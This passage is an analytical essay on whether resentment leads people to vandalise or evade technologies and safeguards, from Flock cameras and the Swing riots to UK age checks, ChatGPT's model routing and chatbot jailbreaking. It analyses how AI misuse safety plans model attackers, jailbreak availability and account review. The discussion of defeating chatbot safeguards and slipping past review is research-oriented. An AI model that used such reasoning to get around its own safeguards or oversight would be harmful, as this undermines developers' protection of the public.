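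Attacks on driverless taxis are harder to interpret. Denver police believe that one man has egged Waymo's taxis about 30 times since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. He stops his car in front of a taxi, traps the taxi with traffic cones and throws eggs at it. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival taxi service. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) names the rival as Lyft and suggests that the man may resent driverless taxis.

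If the man egging Waymo's robotaxis in Denver drives for Lyft, his income is at stake, but egging the cars won't protect it. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Waymo put its total cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 per attack, and its cars drive another 4 million miles every week. Revenge, fun or a wish for attention would explain his behaviour better than gain. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it found no damage, and with so little to fear, even a small satisfaction is enough to make an attack worthwhile.

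Police suspect one man of the thirty Denver attacks, which took place in under three months, so a high number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that many people are involved. No overall count of attacks on driverless taxis seems to exist, so nobody can say whether attacks are growing faster than the number of taxis. Tangermann mentions slashed tyres, graffiti and cars set on fire during riots, but rioters burn ordinary cars too.

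Attacks on driverless cars may harm passengers more than the company. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports an attack that left a passenger helpless and in serious danger. A human driver could at least have tried to get away.

### Licence-plate cameras

The largest recent wave of attacks is on cameras made by Flock Safety, an American company. The cameras photograph passing cars and use AI to record their licence plates, makes and colours, so police can look up where a car has been. Drivers can't easily avoid the cameras, and most had no part in the decision to install them.

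The attacks have spread quickly. BGR's earlier *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* reported them in at least five states. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, wrote that NPR's review of local news had found vandalism in at least 36 states by 21 August 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *Vigilantism comes for Flock*, reported in September that people were cutting cameras down almost daily. News coverage grew along with the attacks, so reporters may have missed many of the early ones.

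Flock has at least 135,000 cameras in the United States, according to Whittaker. If vandals destroyed one every day for a year, they would destroy less than 0.3% of the total. Local damage can be much worse, as in Winona, Minnesota, where somebody cut down and stole all eight of the city's cameras.

Several people have given reasons that concern legitimacy. Gadget Review's *Across the US, Citizens Destroy Flock Cameras in Bold Strike* reports that a man in Virginia admitted destroying 13 cameras and said they violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. In Tennessee, the sheriff's office alleges that Adam Heimerman, an independent candidate for Congress, shot four cameras. Heimerman would not discuss the case, but he is quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026) as saying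 of people who act this way that "they no longer feel like they're being heard".

Some people attack the cameras at least partly to protect themselves. Crozier (2026), in *Leftists destroy numerous Flock cameras*, reports that anonymous radicals have used a blogging platform to coordinate attacks since 2025, and that they see the cameras as a danger to people like themselves. Anyone who expects police to track them has a practical reason to destroy the cameras, whether or not they think the police have a right to use them.

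Heimerman's explanation also has a problem, because officials were listening to many of the critics. Campaigners count at least 100 American cities that have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes a unanimous vote in Lago Vista, a conservative Texas town, to end its contract. If being ignored were the main cause, attacks should have declined as more councils responded, but they increased.

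Imitation may explain the recent rise in camera vandalism. Will Freeman founded DeFlock, a project that maps the cameras and campaigns against them by legal means. In August he told 404 Media, in *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, that vandalism "wasn't much of a thing until like a month ago" and that people on social media had caused it. He also thought it showed that people were upset about cameras installed without their knowledge or consent. Both could be true. Resentment may have built up over years, and videos may then have shown people what to do about it.

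Flock's concessions didn't stop the attacks either. *Flock Safety instituting new privacy measures in response to backlash* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that on 13 August the company cut the time it stores data from 30 days to seven and announced controls against police misuse. Whittaker was still describing near-daily attacks three weeks later. That is too soon to judge the measures, but they gave residents no say over whether a camera stayed.

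A fairer test of Heimerman's claim would compare towns that kept their cameras after a public vote with similar towns that kept them without one. It would have to exclude towns that removed their cameras, since they have none left to attack.

Public sympathy may also lower attackers' risk of punishment. Whittaker cites a poll in which more Americans opposed than supported police use of these cameras, the reverse of a year earlier, and mentions a grand jury of local residents that refused to charge a man accused of destroying one. When police in West Virginia arrested a 20-year-old for defacing cameras, strangers on Facebook offered him absurd alibis, such as rescuing a neighbour's dog from a fire. In the decision rule introduced earlier, perceived legitimacy works through the attacker's conscience. It also affects neighbours and jurors, who are less willing to help punish somebody for damaging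 a system they think has no right to be there. The cameras themselves provide some deterrence, as several had photographed the people accused of attacking them.

Some people also obstruct the cameras legally. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stands beside one a few times a week and blocks its view with a sign on a long pole. He told Anderson, "I don't want to pay to be surveilled." He does this openly and in his own time, so the most plausible explanation is that he believes the cameras are wrong.

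### Threshing machines in 1830

There is no good way to separate the effect of a machine from other causes of anger in today's attacks. Economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) did so for a much older wave, the Swing riots, in *Rage against the Machines*. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

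Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from its husks, had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers who had one needed far fewer people in winter.

Nobody had kept a list of the machines, so Caprettini and Voth identified them from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys. They then compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

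This difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Something else, such as a harsh landowner, could have led to both the machines and the riots. If farmers who feared a riot decided not to buy a machine, the difference could instead understate the machines' effect.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. If machines caused riots, parishes with lighter soil should have had more machines and more riots.

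They did. After allowing for population, occupations and other differences, parishes with no heavy soil had 0.034 more recorded machines on average than parishes with nothing else, and 0.218 more riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of a machine:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 additional riots per recorded machine

Allowing for regional differences raised the estimate to 6.6. Both estimates are surprisingly high, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots and a simple comparison of parishes with more and fewer machines gave less than 0.4 riots per machine.

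Missing records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines appeared in newspaper advertisements in only 36 of those, or 11%. If advertisements and surveys recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. This rough correction makes the result easier to believe.

The argument assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. This is plausible because parishes with light and heavy soil had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on poor relief. They also had similar levels of unrest before 1830, and Caprettini and Voth controlled for how suitable each parish was for cereals in general. A shock to wheat-growing areas in 1830 could still have biased their result, and the harvest that year was poor. But the evidence that machines caused riots is much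 stronger than any available for robots or cameras.

### Lost work or lost say

Caprettini and Voth measured the effect of machines that took away work, but not whether labourers objected to having no say. Hardly any farm labourers could vote in 1830 and farmers had no duty to consult them, so few parishes where labourers had a say were available for comparison.

Lost income seems to have mattered a great deal. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other jobs, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the more distant half. Labourers near towns had no more say over a farmer's machine, but losing threshing work cost them less. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because they could not use the soil method reliably on half the parishes at a time.

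The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, ending villagers' right to graze animals on it. Poverty could explain this, since enclosure made labourers poorer and the machines therefore did them more harm. Resentment could also explain it, since enclosure took away something that many villagers considered theirs by right, and a second imposition may have angered people who would have put up with one.

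The labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots also had something to gain. A farmer without a machine had to hire people to thresh by hand, and other farmers might be deterred from buying one. The riots were therefore more like employees spoiling the data that will train their replacement than sabotage for its own sake, except that the labourers could see exactly which machine had taken their work. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) notes that the riots were also about more than technology.

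The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, offer better evidence about legitimacy because they were often selective. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had used stocking frames for generations and did not object to the frames themselves. They smashed the frames of employers who cut customary pay rates, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings, and often spared those of employers who kept to the old terms. In 1812 the knitters also asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill, and frame-breaking later resumed.

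The Luddites were also trying to protect their wages. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because it put pressure on employers when trade unions were illegal. Pay may explain why the knitters attacked employers at all, but their sense of fair dealing seems to have influenced which ones they chose.

Researchers could look for the same selectivity today. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 after a public outcry and hired Axon, another supplier, instead. If vandals leave Axon's cameras alone, they probably object to how Flock does business. If they attack both equally, they are more likely to object to the tracking itself. The comparison would have to allow for how easily people recognise each brand, since Flock's solar panels make its cameras easy to spot.

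## Resentment of the safety measures themselves

A safeguard restricts people on purpose, so some of them will resent it. But people also bypass safeguards they don't resent, because they want what is blocked. A 15-year-old who bypasses an age check may think the check is fair. It is harder to explain why an adult would bypass the check, since the adult could pass it.

### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and some other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks that keep children away from it. Services can choose the method, and most offer facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture of their face. The guess can be wrong, so the communications regulator, Ofcom, wants services to set a "challenge age" and do a second check on anyone who appears younger, such as matching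 their face to an identity document.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. On the pornography services among them, 68% of completed checks used facial age estimation.

Avoidance of Britain's age checks also grew. Some people get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, though others use VPNs for privacy or security. Proton VPN, which sells the service, reported that hourly sign-ups in Britain rose by more than 1,400% as the checks began. The figure covers only the first hours, and the company has a commercial interest in publicising it.

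Estimates of later VPN use conflict. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey commissioned by the government, cites an earlier Ofcom estimate that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier, and the new figures show 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the checks. These figures suggest that the increase lasted, but Ofcom can't tell how much of it comes from people avoiding age checks.

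Other people gave up or went to other sites. Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, though some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography. Of 17 sites that never introduced checks, 10 gained visitors. Giving up or switching sites avoids a check rather than subverting it. Nobody knows how many adults subverted one by using a VPN or some other means to get past it.

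### Adults' reasons for avoiding checks

Adults who avoid age checks mostly mention privacy. In February 2026 Ofcom surveyed 5,591 people aged 16 and over who had viewed pornography online. Among those who planned to stop because of concerns about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share personal information and 71% distrusted the companies that run the checks.

In Ofcom's report, 96% of people who still viewed pornography but chose not to prove their age had concerns about personal data, the same share as among viewers who had ways to bypass the checks. Such concerns therefore don't explain why some people evade a check and others merely decline it. The report gives no comparable figure for people who completed a check, and many of them may have been just as worried.

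People have reason to worry that age checks will expose their personal data. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Someone who evades a check for fear of another breach may be protecting themselves without resenting it.

People seem to distrust the websites more than the rule. Ofcom interviewed a panel of 20 adults in October 2025, and almost all supported stricter checks in principle, but one said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Ofcom research published before the law took effect (Ofcom, 2022) similarly found that people generally accepted age checks where they expected them, but had very little trust in how adult sites handled data.

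Some people object to the law on principle, and a petition to repeal it drew more than half a million signatures. But signing a petition is legal protest, and Ofcom's figures on people's reasons are about personal data, so neither shows how many people evaded checks on principle.

Others may have had no choice but to get around the checks. The pornography services that Ofcom studied judged, on average, that only 65% of the people they checked were 18 or over, and some of the rest were presumably adults. Many services had no proper appeals process. An adult whom the software wrongly turns away has a practical reason to find another way in, as well as a grievance.

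### Children who get past the checks

Surveys of children give very different figures, depending on what they count as getting round a check.

| Survey | Ages | What children said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Chosen a site, app or game to avoid a check | 53% |
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever got round any check | 39% |
| Ofcom | 13–17 | Got round a strong check in the past year | 5% |
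| Ofcom | 11–17 | Used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people | 5% |

The 39% figure from BMG Research's May 2026 survey of 2,299 children mostly reflects evasion of checks that rely on children to state their own age, such as by ticking a box or entering a date of birth. Fewer than half of the children had ever encountered a stronger check, and some of the evasion must have happened before July 2025. The 5% figures are a better guide to evasion of the new checks, though Ofcom warns that children may not want to admit to it.

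The children who had pretended to be someone else mostly had fairly ordinary reasons. The most common were to use social media (41%), play online games (34%) or chat (30%). Only 20% did it to access adult content.

Children's most common reason for using VPNs was to keep their activity private (30%), while 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. The online-safety charity Internet Matters found no rise in children's VPN use after age checks began. Among children who used VPNs, it found that 66% did so to protect their data and 16% to reach adult content.

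There is little sign of resentment in these findings. Among children who had faced an age check, 56% thought it was meant to protect children from harmful or upsetting content. Those who had used a VPN were more likely than others to have got round a check (56% against 33%), but also slightly more likely to trust that age checks kept their information secure (74% against 69%). If distrust drove evasion, VPN users should trust the checks less than others do.

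When BMG Research asked children who had got round checks what might stop them, 44% chose checks that were harder to beat, 40% the threat of a permanent ban and 39% a message to their parents. These answers fit a simple view that children weigh gain against punishment. But 36% chose a better understanding of the risks, so explaining a restriction may also help.

### ChatGPT users moved to a more cautious model

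In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model without asking users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this happened when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, and users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

OpenAI had given users reason to expect something else. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critical account by an individual, gives the timeline. On 2 September OpenAI described a routing system for moments of "acute distress". On 16 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "treat our adult users like adults". On 27 September somebody published evidence that an undocumented model was answering some messages, and Turley confirmed the test the next day.

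TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* describes many angry threads on Reddit. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that ChatGPT stayed on the restricted model whatever the topic, which contradicts Turley's account. *There’s been no official announcement, no consent, and OpenAI is now pushing* called the practice deceptive, although the replies were labeled "GPT-5". The Decoder later reported that users said trivial things triggered the switch, such as venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

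These complaints are about legitimacy. The users had picked a model from a menu, many of them were paying for it, and OpenAI overruled them without notice. Reactance theory would also predict their anger, because they had lost a choice they were used to making.

Their known actions were much milder than what they said. They posted complaints, contacted customer support, worked out which model was answering, published their findings and voted for critical questions to OpenAI. None of this is adversarial use, because finding out that a safeguard exists doesn't make it fail. Some users may have disguised their messages to avoid the switch or cancelled their subscriptions, but there are no reliable counts of either.

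James Scott's work on covert resistance would predict open protest here. Unlike the Malaysian villagers he studied, who depended on richer farmers, ChatGPT subscribers could complain without risking their income and could move to a competitor.

Age prediction creates a similar dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI began using people's behaviour on ChatGPT to estimate whether they were under 18. Adults it misjudged had to prove their age to have the restrictions lifted, which meant giving up some privacy to correct the system's mistake. Ofcom examined comparable systems at four social media companies and concluded that some had probably missed a significant proportion of children. Adults may find it especially unfair to be restricted by such a system if it also misses many children, but whether this makes them try to trick it is unknown.

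### Automated exam supervision

Students can't easily avoid automated exam supervision, which spread when universities closed their exam halls in 2020. The software typically records students through their webcams and flags behaviour as suspicious. Students at many universities petitioned against it, objecting to strangers seeing their bedrooms, to false accusations, and to software that failed to recognise dark-skinned faces.

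Some of the protests worked. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign decided in 2021 to drop the supervision software Proctorio after students petitioned against it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated the Fourth Amendment by making a student, Aaron Ogletree, show his room on camera before an exam. The student who told Schlund and Zitek about sitting like a mannequin during tests instead complied as stiffly as possible.

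Evidence that resentful students cheat more is missing. In a 2023 review of student surveys, Philip Newton and Keioni Essex found that about 45% of students admitted to cheating in online exams. The most common reason they gave was that they had the opportunity. Admitted cheating rose from about 30% before the pandemic to 55% during it, but this is weak evidence about the effect of supervision, because many exams moved online without any.

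Comparisons of supervised and unsupervised exams suggest that supervision deters cheating. Seife Dendir and Stockton Maxwell found in 2020 that scores in online courses fell after instructors introduced webcam recording. Less cheating would explain the fall, though nervousness on camera could also have lowered honest students' scores.

Proctoring software may deter cheating only because students overestimate how much it detects. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, researchers asked six of 30 students to cheat during an exam supervised by Proctorio, and the software flagged none of them. The researchers compared supervision to a placebo, which helps only because people believe in it. If students learned how little such software detects, they would stop fearing it but still resent it, and the importance of that resentment would become clear only then.

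### Why people attack chatbots' safeguards

Inie, Stray and Derczynski's *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) is the best account of why people attack chatbots. In December 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

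Most of these people attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. People can therefore put sustained effort into attacks out of curiosity, without any grievance. Some were paid to find weaknesses or hoped to be hired for it, and many enjoyed getting credit for sharing a good result.

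Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted to show the public that safeguards break down "when faced with a clever opponent", so that Sam Altman could not claim that OpenAI had powerful AI under control. This participant was protesting and questioning whether the company was fit to run the system, but thought the safeguards were too weak, whereas a user who resents refusals thinks they are too strict.

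Inie and colleagues don't list resentment among the motives. They labelled some interview passages "censorship" and "unwanted safety" on their first reading, but left both labels uncategorised. The subject evidently came up but didn't seem important enough to include in their theory.

Their sample would tend to miss resentful attackers, because they looked for people who shared their methods openly and defined the activity as non-malicious. ChatGPT was also only weeks old at the time, so few people had come to rely on a chatbot, and hardly anyone had seen a company take away a model they liked. The interviews show that people will attack safeguards without resentment, but they are a poor guide to how many resentful users there are now.

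*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports newer interviews with researchers about why they study attacks on language models. Some became interested after seeing users get past safeguards and post the conversations online. Others had entered competitions, wanted to improve safety, or needed to check models against European law. These professional motives reveal little about the users who posted the conversations.

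The largest group with a grievance against safety measures is probably people whose legitimate requests a chatbot has refused. A novelist who is refused a fight scene, for example, may try again. Explaining that the fight is fictional isn't adversarial, because it gives the model accurate information, but claiming a false profession is deception. The novelist mainly wants the scene in both cases, though resentment may make the lie easier to justify, especially if the refusal was absurd.

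On this evidence, resentment is probably a minor motive for finding ways to defeat chatbots' safeguards, since curiosity and professional interest explain that well. It could be a stronger motive for the people who then use those methods, but nobody seems to have asked them.

### Blocked access or resentment

One objection to blaming resentment is that people will evade any safeguard that keeps them from something they want, however fair it seems. In the decision rule's invented example, effort, expected punishment and guilt add up to at most 17, so anyone who expects to gain more than 17 will evade the safeguard even if they consider it completely legitimate.

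Children's behaviour mostly supports the objection. Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement* describes a report in which parents and children largely welcomed the new safety measures, although age checks often seemed easy to get round. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, and 87% of their visits to pornography services lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom suspects that many of these children were moving quickly between sites to find one without a check. If so, they were acting like people who want access, since a child who wanted to defy the checks would have more reason to stay and attack one.

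The objection is much weaker for adults, because an age check that works properly doesn't keep them out. They evade it because they don't want to do what it asks. Their reason could still be the time and risk involved in uploading a passport, rather than resentment. To find out, a website could randomly give some adults a check that runs entirely on their own device and sends only a pass or fail. If evasion nearly disappeared among adults who believed the check worked this way, privacy was the problem. If many still evaded a quick check that kept their data private, they would more likely be objecting to having to prove their age at all.

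Children need a different test, because even a fair check shuts them out. Schools could all keep the same web filter, while a randomly chosen half let pupils question the people who set the rules and hear their reasons. If pupils in both groups tried to get past the filter equally often, wanting access would explain their attempts better than resenting how the rules were imposed.

For chatbots, the best evidence of resentment would be what users do after an unwanted model switch or refusal. Someone who only wants an answer will attack the safeguard that blocks it until they get the answer, or will get it from another chatbot. A resentful user may keep going, or start attacking safeguards unrelated to the original request. OpenAI could test for this by switching models in a random half of eligible conversations and using its records to count later attempts to defeat unrelated safeguards. It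 would have to exclude conversations in which someone might be in danger, since withholding the more cautious model could do real harm.

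## What safety plans assume about their adversaries

A developer has to decide who will attack a safeguard, and how hard they will try, before it can judge whether the safeguard is strong enough. According to the argument's fourth premise, safety plans treat both as given. This is only partly true of current plans. Some address how many adversaries there are and predict that the number will change, but none of the four compared below addresses the possibility that a developer might create adversaries by the way it introduces a system.

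### Who the plans expect

Most published plans concern catastrophes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with dangers such as mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the American government's standards agency, offers voluntary guidelines on misuse that threatens public safety.

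*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example involves a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. It builds on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which recommends that developers first describe the attacker and the harm they are worried about.

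| Plan | Adversaries | Treatment of their number and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, well-funded teams, leading states, malicious staff | Matches protection to attackers' skill and resources |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts, small organisations, insiders | Sets risk tiers by what a model would enable them to do |
| NIST | Criminals, nation states, insiders and others | Asks developers to consider number, motives and willingness |
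| Clymer and colleagues | A "lone wolf" with little expertise and under $30,000 | Assumes a fixed number of attempts a year; experts estimate how long people will persist |

The NIST draft comes closest to contradicting the premise. NIST asks developers to consider the number and motives of malicious actors, and whether a planned release could change how many of them have access to a model. Under this guidance, the number of adversaries depends on how widely a developer releases a model, but not on whether people think the release is fair. If a company made an unpopular change to a chatbot that millions of people already used, the number of people with access would stay the same.

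Other planners also expect adversaries to change. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "the number of potential threat actors" among the things the company monitors. In its summary of the example safety case, the UK AI Security Institute notes that threat environments shift and that developers may need to revisit their assumptions.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that planners overlook how they themselves affect the number of people who become adversaries. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework mentions users' grievances as a cause of misuse. OpenAI's approach may change soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules.

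Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "inability" safety case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with an attack. If that is true, the developer doesn't need to estimate how many angry people might try to misuse the model. Their number starts to matter when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards.

### Where resentment would enter the equation

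Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk with an AI assistant available as

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. An attacker who spends time *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts an estimate of the risk without it.

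In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time. If a project takes 60 days with an unrestricted assistant and getting around the safeguards takes another 30, an attacker needs 90 days to have the same chance of success. Anyone who gives up after 60 days has a smaller chance.

Paid testers show how long evasion takes, but experts have to estimate *a* and *f*. Doubling *a* doubles the risk. Resentment could affect both *a* and *f*, so the equation could account for it without new terms if anyone could measure its effect. Clymer and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of attempts. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious.

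Clymer and colleagues can reasonably assume a fixed number of attempts, because they define an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. An unwanted change to a chatbot seems very unlikely to drive anyone to that. Resentment is more likely to affect how many people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recognise that people with no plans to cause mass harm may find and share jailbreaks that a dangerous person then uses.

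One simulation modeled what would happen if a jailbreak that worked on almost any question suddenly became available. In its example, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, and the developer had promised to respond within one month. But the simulation includes only one such leak and doesn't consider how often leaks might happen.

Anthropic thinks people are most likely to get help with a chemical or biological weapon through publicly known jailbreaks of this kind. It expected highly effective ones to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had become public since it introduced stronger filters in May 2025, but the ones it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

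In a hypothetical example, if people published 12 such jailbreaks a year at random times and the developer fixed each in three days, at least one would be available about 9% of the time. If resentment doubled the number published, that would rise to about 18%. The developer could cancel out the increase by fixing each jailbreak in half the time.

### How many breaches to expect

For an ordinary system with many users, the number of successful attacks to expect is

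expected breaches = users × share who try × attempts each × success per attempt

Suppose a system has a million users, each attacker tries once, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The system flags every attacker's account, and staff can review 1,000 accounts, chosen at random. The table compares the results when three different shares of users attack the system.

| | 0.1% try | 0.156% try | 1% try |
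|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,560 | 10,000 |
| Expected breaches | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one breach | about 10% | about 14% | about 63% |
| Chance that staff review a given attacker | 100% | 64% | 10% |

The last row matters most if one attacker is serious and the rest are just annoyed. Staff are certain to look at the serious attacker's account when 1,000 people try, but they will probably miss it when 10,000 do, even though that attacker has done nothing differently.

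The tenfold rise is only an illustration, and nothing in the research on resentment suggests an effect that large. The middle column is more realistic because it uses the ratio of theft rates at Greenberg's two factories during the pay cut, when the plant given the curt explanation lost about 1.56 times as much as the other. The comparison is loose, since Greenberg measured stolen goods rather than the number of thieves. But an increase of that size would raise the chance of a breach only modestly, while more than a third of attackers would escape review.

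The table's breach probabilities assume that attacks are independent, which is wrong when people share methods. Suppose all 10,000 attackers copy the same trick from a video, and the trick has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on this system. The expected number of breaches is still 1, but the chance of any breach is only 0.01%, because the trick works either for everyone or for no one. More imitators wouldn't make a breach more likely, but they would do far more damage if the trick worked.

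Resentment would therefore raise the chance of a first breach mainly by getting people to look for new tricks, though curious people already do much of that searching for fun. It may have a larger effect on how many people use a trick once someone has published it.

Reviewing accounts at random is also a poor policy. NIST suggests running automated checks first, then having people examine what they find. A system that ranked flagged accounts well could put the serious attacker near the top of the list, no matter how many annoyed users it also flagged.

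Ranking adversaries works less well when annoyed users imitate serious attackers. Someone who wants to embarrass a company may ask its chatbot for bomb-making instructions because the company most wants to block them. An automated check would receive the same request from this user and a serious attacker, who might differ only in what they did next. Banning everyone who makes such a request would stop the attacker but also punish some people who were only testing the system, giving them a new grievance.

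### Testers who are paid to attack

Developers rely on testers to stand in for real opponents. NIST warns that a developer may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, resources or expertise. Clymer and colleagues try to solve this by using testers who are more capable than the people they represent. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with proven skill, pays them a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only when they succeed. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, since that would give them a reason to test it less rigorously.

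These arrangements make it reasonable to assume that testers are at least as skilled as a novice attacker, but they don't show when a real attacker will give up. A tester may stop after a month because the pay no longer seems worth it, while someone who is angry enough may continue for six.

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks depend more directly on goodwill. Anthropic says its rewards may stop working if jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere, so it looks for black markets where people sell them. But a resentful person who would rather embarrass the company than take its money may publish a jailbreak for free. Anthropic also watches for public jailbreaks, so it would probably notice, but only after anyone could use it.

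The example safety case also relies on two explicit assumptions about motive. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the risk that someone will corrupt the model's training data, because "no actor who might poison models is plausibly motivated to assist novices" in making pathogens. They also think nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove its safeguards.

The assumption about poisoning is sound for pathogens, because an illustrator who uses Nightshade wants image models to draw badly and has no interest in helping anyone make a virus. But it would be a mistake to apply it to a system that angry people want to fail, such as a model trained on artists' work without permission.

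### Reports from users

Safety plans also rely on users to report problems. OpenAI lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and warnings from employees. NIST encourages the public to report misuse and advises developers to protect and reward people who report faults.

When people become less willing to report faults, it matters mainly for rare faults. If 20 users notice a fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12%. If resentment halves each user's chance of reporting, that figure rises to about 36%. If 200 users notice the fault, someone will almost certainly report it in either case.

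Resentment may not make people keep quiet. The ChatGPT subscribers who objected to OpenAI's model switching gave the company a lot of feedback. Angry users may be among the most diligent at reporting faults, at least while they still expect the company to respond. Users who have given up on the company are a greater worry, because they may notice a fault and leave without reporting it.

People who want to discredit a system could also report invented faults, which would use up the same staff time as false alarms about accounts. None of the four plans in the table discusses users who do this.

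### Ratings from contractors

Developers train models partly on ratings from people who compare the models' answers. This works only if the ratings are sincere and developers can trust the raters with access to their models.

Anthropic found that it had trusted its raters more than it realised. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company ran its feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside firms had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many of those firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Its February risk report had overlooked the platforms.

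Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. There were so many contractors, and so little to stop them, that this is fairly good evidence that very few wanted to make a biological weapon. It is almost no evidence about lesser misconduct, which the search was not designed to find.

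The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time. Their motives are not public, but they may have been curious, wanted free use of a powerful model, or felt that the company owed them something.

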